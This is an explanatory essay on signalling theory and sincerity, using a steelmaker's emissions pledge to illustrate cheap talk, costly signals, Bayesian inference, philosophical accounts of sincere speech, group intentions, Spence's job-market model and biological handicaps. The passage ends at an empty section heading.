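# Signalling and sincerity: why a costly signal need not reflect an actor's goals

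## Signals, senders and what an observer can infer

Signalling theory is the study of how people or animals can learn something hidden about others from what they say or do. Economists, biologists and political scientists use it, mostly to explain why anyone believes a message from a sender who has a reason to mislead.

A steel manufacturer announces that it will halve its greenhouse gas emissions within ten years. Its managers may care about the climate, but they may also want a cheaper loan, expect a law that would force the cut anyway, or hope that the announcement alone will keep protesters away. Managers with any of these aims could make the same announcement, and several would have reason to spend real money on it. An investor, a regulator or a family living near the plant therefore cannot determine the firm's goals from how much it spends on the pledge.

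### Types, goals and costs

A signal is an observable statement or action from which others infer something they cannot see about the sender. The steelmaker's announcement and its purchase of an electric furnace are both signals. The sender need not intend to inform anyone. In *Job Market Signaling*, Michael Spence (1973) remarked that a student who pays for an education "need not think of himself as signaling", although employers will draw conclusions from the degree.

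Observers are trying to learn the sender's type, meaning its hidden characteristics, which here include what the cut would cost this steelmaker, how good its engineers are, and what it wants. A final goal is something an actor values for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues as a means to something else. A firm is committed if lower emissions are among its final goals, and indifferent if they are not. An indifferent firm may still work hard at cutting emissions, so long as the cuts bring in customers or keep a regulator away. It will stop when the reward stops, which is why it matters in practice whether a firm is committed. When observers are looking for commitment, an indifferent firm is an impostor if it gains from being believed committed, even if it never tells an outright lie.

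Cheap talk is a message that costs the same to send whether or not it is true. A sentence on the firm's website comes close to the pure case. A costly signal either uses up resources, like the electric furnace, or exposes the sender to a later penalty, like a loan contract that raises the interest rate if the firm misses its target. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), describes the same division in relations between states, where an action is costly if it consumes significant resources that the state cannot recover or severely constrains its later decisions. She also explains that the usual advice is to ignore cheap talk because states with benign and malign intentions could equally well take an action that costs nothing.

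Real signals do not always divide neatly into costly signals and cheap talk. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) compares a doctor's framed diploma, a celebrity's endorsement of a cosmetic and a telephone message from an old friend. The doctor faces large penalties for forging a credential. The manufacturer pays the celebrity a fee, and the celebrity's reputation may suffer if the product is bad, but the celebrity may never have used it. Leaving the phone message costs almost nothing, and the friend can say anything in it. An emissions pledge can resemble any of these, depending on what the firm has staked on it.

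How much a signal reveals also depends on what other senders do. Theorists therefore look for equilibria, stable outcomes in which no sender would gain by switching to another signal and observers' beliefs are consistent with what they later see. Spence called an employer's beliefs self-confirming when the workers hired on the basis of those beliefs gave the employer no reason to revise them. In a separating equilibrium, different types send different signals, so the signal reveals the type. For example, committed firms pledge and indifferent firms keep quiet. In a pooling equilibrium, every type sends the same signal, so an observer learns nothing from it about the sender's type. Sobel notes that equilibria can also be partly revealing, with some types sharing a signal and others not. Most pledges are presumably partly revealing.

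Pooling can happen even when signals are costly. Rasmusen (2005) gives an example in *Signalling* in which able and less able workers all pay for the same education, because an employer would assume that anyone without it was less able. The employer therefore cannot use education to tell which workers are more able. Steelmakers could end up in the same position if customers came to assume that any company without an audited climate plan was a polluter.

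### How far a pledge should move an opinion

When a signal does not fully separate senders who have a trait from those who don't, an observer can use Bayes' rule to work out how strongly the signal indicates the trait. The observer starts with how probable the trait was before the signal arrived, then divides how often senders with the trait send the signal by how often senders without it do. The result is called the likelihood ratio.

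Suppose there are 100 steelmakers and an investor thinks that 30 of them are committed, without knowing which. Suppose also that 80% of committed firms make a pledge and 40% of indifferent firms do. Then 24 committed firms and 28 indifferent ones have pledged, and the probability that a firm with a pledge is committed is

(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.40) = 0.24 / 0.52 ≈ 0.46.

The likelihood ratio is 2, so a pledge raises the investor's estimate that a firm is committed from 30% to about 46%. A firm that has pledged is still more likely to be indifferent than committed. Silence is also informative, since only 6 of the 48 firms that made no pledge, or 12.5%, are committed.

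If 80% of the indifferent firms pledge too, 24 committed firms and 56 indifferent ones pledge, and the estimated chance that a pledging firm is committed stays at 30%. A signal is evidence for a trait only if senders with the trait send it more often than senders without it. If the worst polluters face the most pressure to pledge, indifferent firms might pledge more often than committed ones, and a pledge should then lower an investor's estimate that the firm is committed.

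The same arithmetic applies to cost. If, with the original figures, firms must now pay for an outside audit in order to pledge, and half the pledging firms in each group drop out, 12 committed firms and 14 indifferent ones remain. The committed share is still 46% (12 out of 26). The audit fee has halved the number of pledges, but the remaining pledges are no better as evidence of commitment. They would be better evidence only if the fee had deterred a larger share of the indifferent firms than of the committed ones. Rasmusen makes the corresponding point about schooling, that if education cost able and less able workers the same, the less able would imitate the able.

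The 40% is the hardest number to obtain in practice, because nobody has a list of indifferent firms from which to count the ones that pledge. An observer has to estimate it by asking what a firm that did not care about emissions at all would gain from pledging, and whether that gain would be worth the cost.

Two investors who agree on all the frequencies may rationally reach different conclusions, since they may have started from different estimates. One who thought that only 10 of the 100 firms were committed would move to about 18% on hearing a pledge. Actual observers, however, often depart from the rule. Yarhi-Milo examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on how American officials judged Soviet intentions under Presidents Carter and Reagan, and how British officials judged those of Nazi Germany. The record best fitted an account in which political leaders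 sometimes disregard costly signals and give weight to vivid impressions, while intelligence organisations concentrate on the adversary's weapons. In *The Personal Touch* (2012), Hall and Yarhi-Milo argued that leaders treat their personal impressions of other leaders as credible indicators of sincerity.

Yarhi-Milo's account also predicts that officials who already distrust an adversary will tend to attribute its reassuring moves to economic or domestic interests. Sometimes they will be right. A government short of money might shrink its army whatever its aims abroad, in which case the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Officials are biased when they choose this explanation only because they distrust the adversary, since their starting estimate already reflects that distrust.

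### Signals and indices

Scholars in several fields arrived at these ideas within a few years of one another. Spence argued that employers who cannot observe an applicant's productivity can infer it from education if education costs productive people less. Sobel names Spence's paper and Amotz Zahavi's 1975 work on animals as the earliest on signalling games. In Zahavi's account, a strong deer grows extra-large antlers to show that it can survive with them, an idea biologists call the handicap principle. Before either of them, the political scientist Robert Jervis had published *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), about how states project images of themselves and read those of others. Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler, in H-Diplo | ISSF's *Tribute to the Life, Scholarship, and Legacy of Robert Jervis* (2022), recall that Jervis described the book's driving idea as "why should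 we believe anything?" Snyder writes in *Robert Jervis*, a 2000 profile, that the book combined Thomas Schelling's work on the credibility of threats with the sociologist Erving Goffman's work on how people present themselves in everyday life.

Jervis distinguished signals from indices. A signal in this narrower sense has the meaning that sender and receiver have given it by convention. During the Cold War, dispersing strategic bombers meant that a government was moving closer to nuclear war. Jervis pointed out that the United States could just as well have announced that flying a flag with a mushroom cloud on it over a missile base would mean that it took a crisis very seriously. An index is behaviour or evidence that observers believe is too costly to fake, or too much a part of what the actor is. Its reliability depends on whether the observer is right about what it indicates. In Yarhi-Milo's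 example of social unrest, an official who believes that governments start wars to distract their citizens from trouble at home will read riots in a rival country as a warning, since the rival is unlikely to stage riots for the sake of its image, while an official who rejects that theory will see nothing in them worth reporting.

For the steelmaker, the text of the pledge is a signal in Jervis's sense, and the coal arriving at the plant is an index. But if the firm learns that analysts are counting the coal trucks, it may start moving its coal by another route. Jervis's book discusses at length how actors manipulate indices, and how they attach meanings to signals and indices or detach them, which he called coupling and decoupling.

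The meanings of "signal" and "index" have since changed. Spence borrowed the terms from Jervis but used "index" for attributes that a job applicant cannot alter, such as age, and "signal" for those the applicant can, such as an expensive education. Snyder writes that people now commonly refer to Jervis's signals and indices as cheap talk and costly signals. Stacie Goddard and Ronald Krebs, also in the H-Diplo | ISSF tribute, think this translation loses something. On their reading, Jervis held that behaviour does not convey information automatically, however costly it is, and that words are more than cheap talk, since decision-makers almost never ignore another government's account of its motives, though they seldom take it at face value. Bayes' rule partly supports them, because an observer can learn a sender's type from behaviour only if different types behave differently, and the cost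 of the behaviour does not by itself determine whether they do. Economists now usually use "signal" for both free statements and costly acts, but "index" remains useful for evidence that the sender cannot easily alter.

### Reliable, sincere, kept

People who argue over whether a pledge is "credible" may be asking any of three questions. The first is whether the pledge is reliable evidence of something, which depends on how often the two occur together. This question can't be answered until that something is specified, since a pledge may be good evidence of a firm's wealth but poor evidence of its goals. The second is whether the sender is sincere, meaning that the belief, desire or intention it expresses matches the one it has, though philosophers disagree about what exactly has to match. The third is whether the sender will do what it says. This depends only partly on the sender's state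 of mind, because promises also fail for lack of money or skill, and sometimes come true by accident.

A yes to any one of these is compatible with a no to the other two.

| Case | Reliable about something? | Meant? | Done? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm buys a climate plan that poorer rivals cannot afford, to impress lenders, and shelves it as it always intended. | Yes, about its wealth | No | No |
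| Managers sign the free pledge that every rival has signed, fully intend to keep it, and lose the company to a buyer who drops it. | No | Yes | No |
| Managers sign the same free pledge with no thought of keeping it, and a new law then forces them to make the cut. | No | No | Yes |

A promise can be sincere without revealing the sender's final goals. Yarhi-Milo distinguishes a state's intentions, meaning its plans towards the existing order, from its motives for having those plans, and the same distinction applies to firms. A steelmaker that is indifferent to the climate may fully intend to halve its emissions because it will pay more interest on a loan if it misses that target. Its managers are sincere when they announce the plan, but not if they add that they are acting out of concern for the climate. An investor who only wants to forecast emissions over the life of the loan can perhaps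 disregard the claim about motive and study the loan contract. Whether that claim is true matters a good deal to a family living near the plant, because they will still be there after the firm has repaid the loan and the interest penalty no longer applies.

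## What makes a statement sincere

Philosophers have mostly treated sincerity as a property of single speech acts, the things people do by speaking, such as asserting, promising or thanking. John Searle gave the standard account in *Speech Acts* (1969). Each kind of speech act expresses a particular state of mind. Assertions express beliefs, requests express desires, and promises express intentions. The act is sincere if the speaker really has that state of mind. In *Straight talk*, Eriksson (2009) calls this the orthodox view among philosophers. A speaker can express a belief, in this sense, without holding it. If a witness saw Jane steal a car but says that John stole it, she expresses the belief that John did it, and she is insincere because she does not believe it.

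A steelmaker's press release may contain several speech acts. "We will halve our emissions" is a promise, "our new furnace burns no coal" is an assertion, and "we are grateful to our neighbours for their patience" expresses gratitude. The managers may be sincere in some of these sentences but not others.

Searle's condition concerns only the speaker's state of mind at the time of speaking, so a sincere statement can be false. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Williams's book on truthfulness gives the example of someone who shouts a warning about a bear when the approaching figure is an enemy in a bear suit. A sincere statement need not be a costly signal, as when a passer-by tells a stranger the time. It can also serve the speaker's interests, since people often gain by telling the truth. Speakers may later abandon what they sincerely said, so a manager who drops a promise in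 June may have meant it in January. Several AI companies have revised their safety pledges, but the revisions alone do not show whether the companies meant the original wording.

### True words that mislead

Bernard Williams (2002), in *Truth and Truthfulness*, treated sincerity as a virtue, the form of trustworthiness that concerns speech. He began with the disposition to make sure that one's assertions express what one believes, and argued that trustworthiness requires more. In his example, a woman who has been opening another person's mail tells that person, "Someone has been opening your mail." Her statement is true and she believes it, so it is not a lie, which Williams defined as an assertion that the speaker believes to be false, made to deceive the hearer about its content. But anyone who found out that she had opened the mail would hesitate to trust her again.

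She has exploited what the philosopher Paul Grice called a conversational implicature, something a speaker suggests by choosing to say one thing rather than another. People who say "someone" normally mean someone other than themselves. A steelmaker could do the same by announcing that emissions from its main plant have fallen by a third, when it has moved a third of that plant's production to a subsidiary.

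Aquinas and Kant held that lying is always wrong but that misleading people in other ways is sometimes permissible. Some Catholic writers tell with approval how Saint Athanasius was rowing on a river when he met pursuers who asked where Athanasius was. He replied, "Not far away," and rowed on. Williams thought that when deceiving a persecutor is justified, it makes no moral difference whether one does it by lying or by implying something false. In ordinary conversation, hearers rely on both what speakers say and what they imply.

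Williams allowed an exception for settings that are adversarial but governed by rules. Ministers in the British Parliament may choose what to mention and what to leave out, but they may not lie, so a persistent questioner can force them either to tell the truth or to fall embarrassingly silent. He thought some commercial dealings worked in a similar way. A lender's lawyers reviewing the steelmaker's loan application are roughly like that questioner, since they can press for whatever it leaves out. A family reading the firm's billboard cannot do this, and will take in the implicature along with the words.

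The difference between Searle and Williams matters when a speaker wants the promised result only as a means, like the steelmaker that will cut its emissions to avoid a higher interest rate. Its promise meets Searle's condition. But suppose the managers intend to make the cuts only while a government subsidy lasts, and the announcement does not mention the subsidy. Most intentions have unspoken conditions, such as a dinner guest's promise to come, which everyone assumes will not hold if she falls ill, so nobody feels deceived. The steelworks' neighbours do not assume that the cuts depend on a subsidy, and would want to know. On Williams's account, the managers fall short of sincerity by letting the neighbours think the cuts do not depend on it, even if the managers expect the subsidy to continue.

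Moran's *Problems of Sincerity* (2005) objected to another part of Williams's account, the claim that insincere assertions aim to misinform the hearer. In Moran's example, a student in an exam gives the causes of the American Civil War that his lecturer taught, although he is unconvinced. He asserts things he does not believe without trying to mislead the examiner about the war or his own opinions. Some corporate language is similar. If every reader knows that companies copied a paragraph written by their trade association, the paragraph may be insincere without deceiving anyone.

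### Speakers who are wrong about themselves

Searle's condition also gives odd results when people misjudge their own minds. Eriksson describes a man who wrongly believes that he likes cherries and says that he does. He is doing his best to be open, but he is not sincere on the orthodox view because he lacks the attitude he expresses. A woman who wants to shut down an ice-cream factory tells its guards that she loves vanilla, which she believes to be a lie. She does like vanilla without knowing it, so she is sincere on the orthodox view.

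To fix this, Michael Ridge proposed that a speech act is sincere if the speaker believes she has the state of mind she takes her words to express. This definition reverses both verdicts. Eriksson suspects that people use the word "sincere" in several ways and that no single definition is right. He adds his own conception, which requires the speaker to intend to inform the hearer and sometimes also to have a proper justification for what she says. A founder who promises to halve emissions without having asked an engineer whether it is possible could meet Searle's and Ridge's conditions but would probably not meet Eriksson's.

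Errors about oneself may also be useful. The biologist Robert Trivers suggested in 1976 that people deceive themselves to deceive others better. *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) developed the idea. A liar may give herself away by showing signs of conscious deceit, and she has to keep track of both the truth and the story. Someone who believes the story has neither problem, and others may punish her less if it turns out to be false.

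Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested part of this in an experiment described in Imperfect Cognitions' *Persuasion and self-persuasion* (2020). Participants took an intellectual test and then bet money on how well they had done, which gave them a reason to report their real beliefs. Those who knew they would have a chance to earn money by persuading others were more confident about their performance. The experimenters also manipulated confidence directly and found that greater confidence made people more persuasive, through both what they said and how they behaved.

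The effect also occurs outside the laboratory. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studied international debating competitions, where the organisers assign teams at random to argue for or against a motion. The debaters' factual beliefs shifted towards the side they were assigned, and they became more confident in their position. The shifts were smaller than in laboratory studies, but they persisted after an hour of exchanging arguments and when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger. Because the assignment was random, the debaters' prior opinions cannot explain the difference between the two sides.

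The evidence that self-deception evolved for this purpose is weaker. *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others* reports that observers also overrate people who overestimate their own ability at a task, which fits the theory. But observers also underrated people who underestimated themselves, and it is hard to see what those people gained. Observers may just accept people's own estimates of their ability. *Self-Deception Reduces Cognitive Load* found that participants reported less mental effort when deceiving themselves than when deceiving someone else. Von Hippel and Trivers would expect this result, but the study relied on participants' own reports of their effort.

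An investor who meets the steelmaker's chief executive and concludes that she is sincere may be right. But if defending the plan for a year would have convinced almost anyone in her job, her belief in it is poor evidence that it will work. As Moran observes, even a sincere assertion can be no more reliable than the speaker's self-knowledge.

### Speakers who do not care what is true

In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes the bullshitter as neither honest nor a liar. A liar has to track the truth to steer people away from it, whereas a bullshitter "pays no attention to it at all". A manager who announces a 50% cut because a rival has announced 45%, without considering whether the firm could or would make it, has no settled intention either to keep the promise or to break it. By Searle's condition the promise is insincere because the manager does not intend to keep it,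 but an investigator would find no secret plan to break it.

Frankfurt thought this made bullshit a greater enemy of the truth than lying. Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra (2024), in *Bayesian Bullshit*, examined the claim with a standard model of cheap talk. Suppose that an adviser knows how clean a steelworks is, on a scale from 0 to 1 on which every value is equally likely beforehand. An investor wants to estimate the value as closely as possible. The adviser wants the estimate to come out too high by a known amount, b, and can say only "clean" or "dirty". In the informative equilibrium, the adviser says "dirty" when the true value is below

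t = 0.5 − 2b.

If b is 0.2, the threshold is 0.1, so the adviser calls only the dirtiest tenth of plants dirty. The investor then estimates 0.05 on hearing "dirty" and 0.55 on hearing "clean". For a plant at the threshold, the adviser would like an estimate of 0.3, which is halfway between the two, and so has no reason to prefer either word. The investor's average squared error is about 0.061, compared with 0.083 without advice.

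Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the adviser is a bullshitter, who knows nothing about the plant and wants the estimate to be high or low. A bullshitter who wants it high always says "clean". This makes "clean" less informative, and Srivastava and colleagues prove that the investor is always worse off. In the example, the error rises to about 0.064.

A bullshitter who wants the estimate low always says "dirty". The investor therefore gives the word less weight, and her estimate after hearing it is 0.24 instead of 0.05. Because the word now lowers her estimate less, the informed adviser becomes more forthcoming and is willing to use it for the dirtiest 23% of plants. The two messages then divide the plants more evenly, and the error falls to about 0.054. If b is 0.1, however, the noise the bullshitter adds outweighs this gain, and the same formulas give the investor a larger error whether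 the bullshitter wants the estimate high or low.

The result counts against Frankfurt's claim as a universal rule, but the model makes a narrower comparison than he did. Its "liar" says nothing false and deceives only by leaving things out. The investor also knows exactly how likely she is to be facing a bullshitter and what the bullshitter wants. Frankfurt was partly worried that people overestimate their ability to recognise bullshit, and an investor who put the chance of facing a bullshitter at 1% when it was 10% would not discount the messages correctly.

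### Whether a company can mean what it says

Suppose the steelmaker's founder announces that the firm will halve its emissions, and means it, but most of the directors do not intend to pay for the work. The founder is sincere, but whether the firm is sincere depends on whether a firm can have intentions and, if it can, whose minds or decisions determine them.

Searle thought that groups could intend things, but only through their members, with no separate group mind. *Speech acts and intentionality* (Lepore, 1998) explains that each footballer on a team has an intention of the form "we intend to play football", and that this intention exists in the player's own brain. On this view, the founder has an intention of the form "we intend to halve our emissions", but she is wrong to think the directors share it, so the firm has no collective intention for the pledge to express.

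Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can be an agent in its own right if its procedures give it reasonably consistent beliefs and goals and it acts on them. The group's attitudes depend on those of its members, but need not match the majority's view on the same question. Suppose three directors agree that the firm should halve its emissions only if the cut is both worthwhile and affordable.

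| Director | Worthwhile? | Affordable? | Halve emissions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote on all three questions, the board contradicts itself. It can avoid this by voting on only the first two and accepting what follows, but the firm then adopts a plan that two of its three directors oppose. On List and Pettit's account, the firm can still count as intending the cut if it budgets for the furnace and holds managers to the schedule. Whether the founder's pledge states the firm's intention therefore depends mainly on who has authority. Her intention may become the firm's if she controls enough votes to direct the spending, but the firm does not have the intention she announced if the board controls the budget and has refused the money.

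In *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021), Jennifer Lackey argues that a group believes something only if enough of its operative members, those with the relevant authority to decide, believe it on grounds that fit together. On her account, a group lies when it states something it believes to be false, intending to deceive. She rejects the view, held by some philosophers, that a group believes whatever its members jointly agree to accept as its view. If a tobacco company's directors all knew that smoking was dangerous but agreed, for the sake of profits, that the company's position would be that it is safe, this view would imply that the company believed its own denials and so could not be lying.

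The founder may be authorised to speak for the steelmaker and say that it plans to halve its emissions, while the directors know it has no such plan. In that case the firm has stated something it believes to be false, but whether it has lied depends on the directors' purpose. If they let her speak because her obvious conviction would reassure lenders, the firm has lied through her, even though she was sincere. If they learned of the speech from the newspapers, it is harder to find an intention to deceive anywhere in the firm.

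The organisation theorist Nils Brunsson thought such gaps were to be expected. In *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989) he argued that organisations face people with incompatible demands, and meet some demands with talk and others with action. The steelmaker's communications staff deal with protesters and journalists, while its production managers deal with customers who want cheap steel. Each department may do its job honestly. The founder's speech satisfies one audience and the board's budget satisfies another. The speech may even make it easier to postpone the furnace, because it relieves the pressure to buy one. Brunsson called this arrangement "hypocrisy" without implying that any individual was a hypocrite.

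His account is probably the most useful for forecasting emissions, since it focuses on the budget rather than the founder's demeanour. It is less helpful for deciding whom to blame, which seems to require Lackey's questions about who knew what and what they hoped to achieve. The same problem arises for states, as when a foreign minister sincerely promises aid that only a hostile parliament can approve.

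### Why people dislike hypocrites

A hypocrite, in the everyday sense, condemns behaviour that she engages in herself. In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) proposed that people object to this because the condemnation falsely signals that the speaker behaves well. Their first study found that people do take condemning immoral behaviour as a sign of moral goodness. The second found that it was more convincing than saying outright that one behaves morally, perhaps because criticising others sounds less like boasting.

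The third study described in the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* compared hypocrites with liars. Of two characters who illegally downloaded music, participants thought less of the one who had condemned the practice than of the one who had denied doing it. In Williams's terms, the first character misled by implicature and the second lied, so the tradition of Aquinas and Kant would suggest the opposite judgment.

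In the fourth study, some characters condemned a behaviour but admitted that they sometimes did it. Participants thought them no worse than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. This is the strongest evidence for the theory. If people disliked hypocrites mainly for failing to live up to their principles, the admission should not have helped, because these characters also failed and had only avoided giving a false impression of their conduct. The studies measured opinions of individual characters, though, and people may judge a company differently.

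Softening a principle may hurt an actor's reputation more than admitting to a lapse. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology about a 2023 study of the social penalties for nuanced moral stances, Huppert and colleagues report that people who admit to moral nuance fare even worse than hypocrites. If the finding carries over to firms, a steelmaker that promised to cut emissions "unless steel prices collapse" could lose more goodwill than a rival that made an unconditional promise and later broke it.

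## How a signal's cost separates senders

An observer who cannot tell whether a promise is sincere can still ask which senders would find it worth making. A cost helps the observer only if it deters some kinds of sender more than others, and the audit fee in the steelmaker example did not. Economists usually use Spence's job-market model to explain how a cost can separate senders.

### Spence's model

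In Spence's model, an employer is hiring from two groups of workers. Each worker produces output worth 1 in one group and 2 in the other, but the employer cannot tell them apart until she has hired them. She can see how much education each applicant has, measured on a single scale, y. Reaching level y costs a less productive worker y and a more productive worker y/2, counting effort and boredom as well as fees. Education adds nothing to output, so the employer can learn from it only by considering who would choose it.

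Suppose she believes that anyone with education of at least y* is productive. She pays those workers 2 and everyone else 1. Nobody then gains by choosing any level except 0 or y*, since a little education costs something and earns nothing, and education beyond y* only adds to the cost. Less productive workers stay away if

1 > 2 − y*, which means y* > 1.

Productive workers study if

2 − y*/2 > 1, which means y* < 2.

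Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups. At 1.5, a less productive worker would have 0.5 left after costs by studying and 1 by staying uneducated, while a productive worker who studies has 1.25 left. The employer finds that her belief was correct and has no reason to change it.

Making the signal more expensive does not make it more informative. Productive workers spend 0.55 on education if the requirement is 1.1 and 0.95 if it is 1.9, but the employer learns the same thing in both cases, so the extra spending is a pure loss. If the two groups are equally large, even the productive workers would prefer no signalling, because the employer would then pay everyone the average of 1.5.

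A difference in costs does not guarantee separation either. Spence imagined education that came only in blocks of one unit or three. Three units would cost a productive worker 1.5, which is more than the wage rise, and one unit would cost too little to distinguish the groups. The employer's beliefs also matter. Suppose the groups are equal in size, the employer requires 1.5 units of education for the higher wage, and she pays uneducated applicants a wage of 1.5 because she believes they are an ordinary mixture of the two groups. A productive worker would then lose by studying. Nobody studies, so she never meets an educated applicant whose work might change her mind about uneducated applicants.

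### Single crossing

Separation usually depends on what theorists call the single-crossing condition. As Sobel states it, if one type of sender is willing to move to a costlier signal in return for a better response, every higher type must strictly prefer to make the same move. Let U(t, s, a) be the payoff to type t from sending signal s and receiving response a. Then for any higher signal s′ and any higher type t′,

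if U(t, s′, a′) ≥ U(t, s, a), then U(t′, s′, a′) > U(t′, s, a).

In Spence's model, a less productive worker needs a wage rise of 1 to make another unit of education worthwhile, and a productive worker needs only 0.5. On a graph with education on the horizontal axis and wages on the vertical, the combinations that a worker finds equally good form a line. These lines are twice as steep for less productive workers, so a line for one group can cross a line for the other only once, which gives the single-crossing condition its name.

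The condition ranks senders by how willing they are to bear the cost of a signal, and an observer learns roughly where a sender falls in that ranking. Whether the observer also learns about the sender's skill, wealth or goals depends on why some senders are more willing than others. Spence noted that the costs of education might correlate with one kind of ability and not with another, so the same degree could be informative for only some jobs.

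He also allowed that people may enjoy education, which lowers its cost in the model. A degree therefore shows that the higher wage was worth the cost of studying for this person, but not that the person likes studying. Suppose the requirement is 1.5 and half the workers in each group like studying, so that the course itself is worth 0.2 to them. Productive workers end up with 1.45 if they like it and 1.25 if they don't. Both amounts are more than the 1 they would earn without a degree, so they all study. Less productive workers would end up with only 0.7 even if they like it, so none of them study. Half the graduates like studying, the same share as in the population, so the degree would not help an employer find such people.

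### The cost to an impostor

In Spence's model, the education requirement must exceed 1 to keep less productive workers from passing themselves off as productive. It must be below 2 only so that productive workers will bother to study. The groups can separate even if studying costs productive workers nothing. If they could study for free, or liked it so much that they would pay to do it, a degree that cost less productive workers 1.5 would still separate the groups. Rasmusen makes this point in his textbook, although he calls such signalling "nonstrategic", since the productive workers are getting the education they would have wanted anyway.

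To judge a signal, people need to know what the same act would have cost an impostor and what the impostor would have gained from it, rather than how much the sender paid. A steelmaker that spends a fortune on a new furnace has not shown that it is committed if an indifferent firm would have found the same furnace profitable.

Whether a signal separates senders depends on the impostor's reward as well as the signal's cost. In one of Rasmusen's examples, less able workers produce 2 and able workers produce 5.5, and a course costs the less able 4 and the able about 1.45. Passing for able would raise a less able worker's wage by 3.5, which is less than the course costs them, so only able workers take it. Rasmusen then raises the able workers' output to 12. Passing for able would now raise a less able worker's wage by 10, while the course still costs them 4, so they would take it too and the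 course would no longer separate the two groups.

### Four kinds of steelmaker

In Spence's model, workers differ in one hidden trait, apart from any taste for study. Firms that make climate pledges differ in at least two relevant hidden traits: how much emissions cuts would cost them and whether they value the cuts in themselves. Suppose half of 100 steelmakers are clean, meaning their plants can meet the target cheaply, and half are dirty. Half of each group are committed to the cuts and half are indifferent to them, giving four types of 25 firms each.

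A firm that pledges and delivers earns a reward of 10 from customers and lenders. Delivery costs a dirty firm 12 and a clean firm 6. Committed firms also value the cut itself, at 1 to begin with. To keep the example simple, assume that every firm that pledges has to deliver, and that a silent firm neither gains nor loses. A firm will then pledge if

reward + value it places on the cut > cost of delivery.

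The table gives each type's net gain from pledging under three sets of figures. Firms with a positive number pledge.

| | Reward 10, cut valued at 1 | Reward 10, cut valued at 3 | Reward 4, cut valued at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty, indifferent | −2 | −2 | −8 |
| Dirty, committed | −1 | 1 | −5 |
| Clean, indifferent | 4 | 4 | −2 |
| Clean, committed | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Share of pledging firms that are clean | 100% | 67% | 100% |
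| Share of pledging firms that are committed | 50% | 67% | 100% |

With the original figures, all the clean firms pledge and none of the dirty ones do. The committed firms' extra 1 is too small to change any firm's decision. The pledge therefore shows that a firm is clean, but it is no evidence that the firm is committed, since half of the firms that pledge are committed, the same share as among all firms. An observer might easily make the mistake of concluding that the pledge sorts firms by their goals, because it is costly, firms keep it, and it reliably separates one kind of firm from another.

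If committed firms value the cut at 3, the dirty ones start to pledge too. Every committed firm now pledges, as do half the indifferent ones, so the likelihood ratio is 2 and two thirds of the pledging firms are committed. This makes the pledge better evidence that a firm is committed but worse evidence that it is clean.

When the reward falls to 4, clean but indifferent firms stop pledging because the money no longer covers their costs, leaving only clean, committed firms. A smaller reward can thus make a pledge better evidence of a firm's goals, since a firm that will act for little money probably has some other reason.

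Lowering the reward does not always raise the committed share. With the cut valued at 3, a reward of 8 would bring in all the clean firms and no dirty ones, so lowering the reward from 10 to 8 would reduce the committed share from two thirds to a half. The share would fall because this change drives away committed dirty firms, but lowering the reward from 8 to 4 would raise it by driving away indifferent clean firms.

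A smaller reward can make pledges better evidence of commitment, but it can also reduce the number of firms that cut their emissions. At a reward of 4, 25 firms cut their emissions instead of 75, and a third of the silent firms are committed ones that cannot afford to pledge. A government that mainly wants lower emissions should prefer the larger reward, even though it will learn less about which firms care.

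Observers can learn more from a pledge if they already know something about the firm's costs. At a reward of 10, a pledge from a firm they know to be dirty proves that it is committed, because an indifferent dirty firm would not pledge for that reward. The same pledge from a firm they know to be clean does not change their estimate of whether it is committed.

So far the reward has been fixed, but customers may pay more for a pledge that they take as a sign of commitment. Suppose the reward is 8 multiplied by the probability that a pledging firm is committed, and committed firms value the cut at 3. If only clean, committed firms pledged, the reward would be 8. Delivery costs a clean firm 6, so clean, indifferent firms would start to pledge too. If all of them did, the probability would fall to a half and the reward to 4, and some would stop pledging. The number of pledges settles where the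 reward is 6. At that point about a third of the clean, indifferent firms pledge, and the chance that a pledging firm is committed is 75%. An audience that values evidence of commitment gives indifferent firms a reason to produce it, which weakens the evidence. Real firms also differ by degrees in cost and conviction, so pledges seldom sort them as neatly as they sort the four types in this example.

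### Handicaps in biology

Biologists came to costly signals by a different route, asking why peahens prefer males whose tails seem to put them in danger. In *Mate Selection*, Zahavi (1975) suggested that peahens prefer these males because of the danger. Long, bright plumes make a peacock easier for predators to see and perhaps slower to escape, so a male that has survived with them has passed a test. A male of equal quality without the plumes would be fitter, but the female could not pick him out. She accepts a handicapped mate in return for some assurance about his quality, since a male cannot pass the test by bluffing. Zahavi later extended the idea into a general principle that signals must be costly to be reliable.

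Other biologists doubted that the idea worked until Grafen (1990), in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, built a mathematical model that he said vindicated it. In the model, each male has a quality that females cannot see and chooses how much to advertise, and females judge his quality from the advertising. Grafen assumed that display reduces a male's fitness and that a better opinion among females increases it. His key condition, which is the single-crossing condition in different notation, is that display must reduce fitness less for better males, relative to what they gain from being thought better.

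He gave an example in which a male's chance of survival is p at the minimum advertising level of 1, and pᵃ at level a. If p is 0.8 for one male and 0.4 for another, increasing their display from 1 to 2 lowers the stronger male's chance to 0.64 and the weaker male's to 0.16. If the bigger display would also double the number of mates that either could expect, the stronger male gains, since 2 × 0.64 is more than 0.8, but the weaker male loses, since 2 × 0.16 is less than 0.4.

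At equilibrium in Grafen's model, better males display more and females judge every male correctly. He concluded that any trait that signals quality "must be a handicap" and wrote that natural selection favours the signal because it reduces its bearer's fitness. The handicap principle then became the standard textbook explanation of reliable signals.

### What the critics changed

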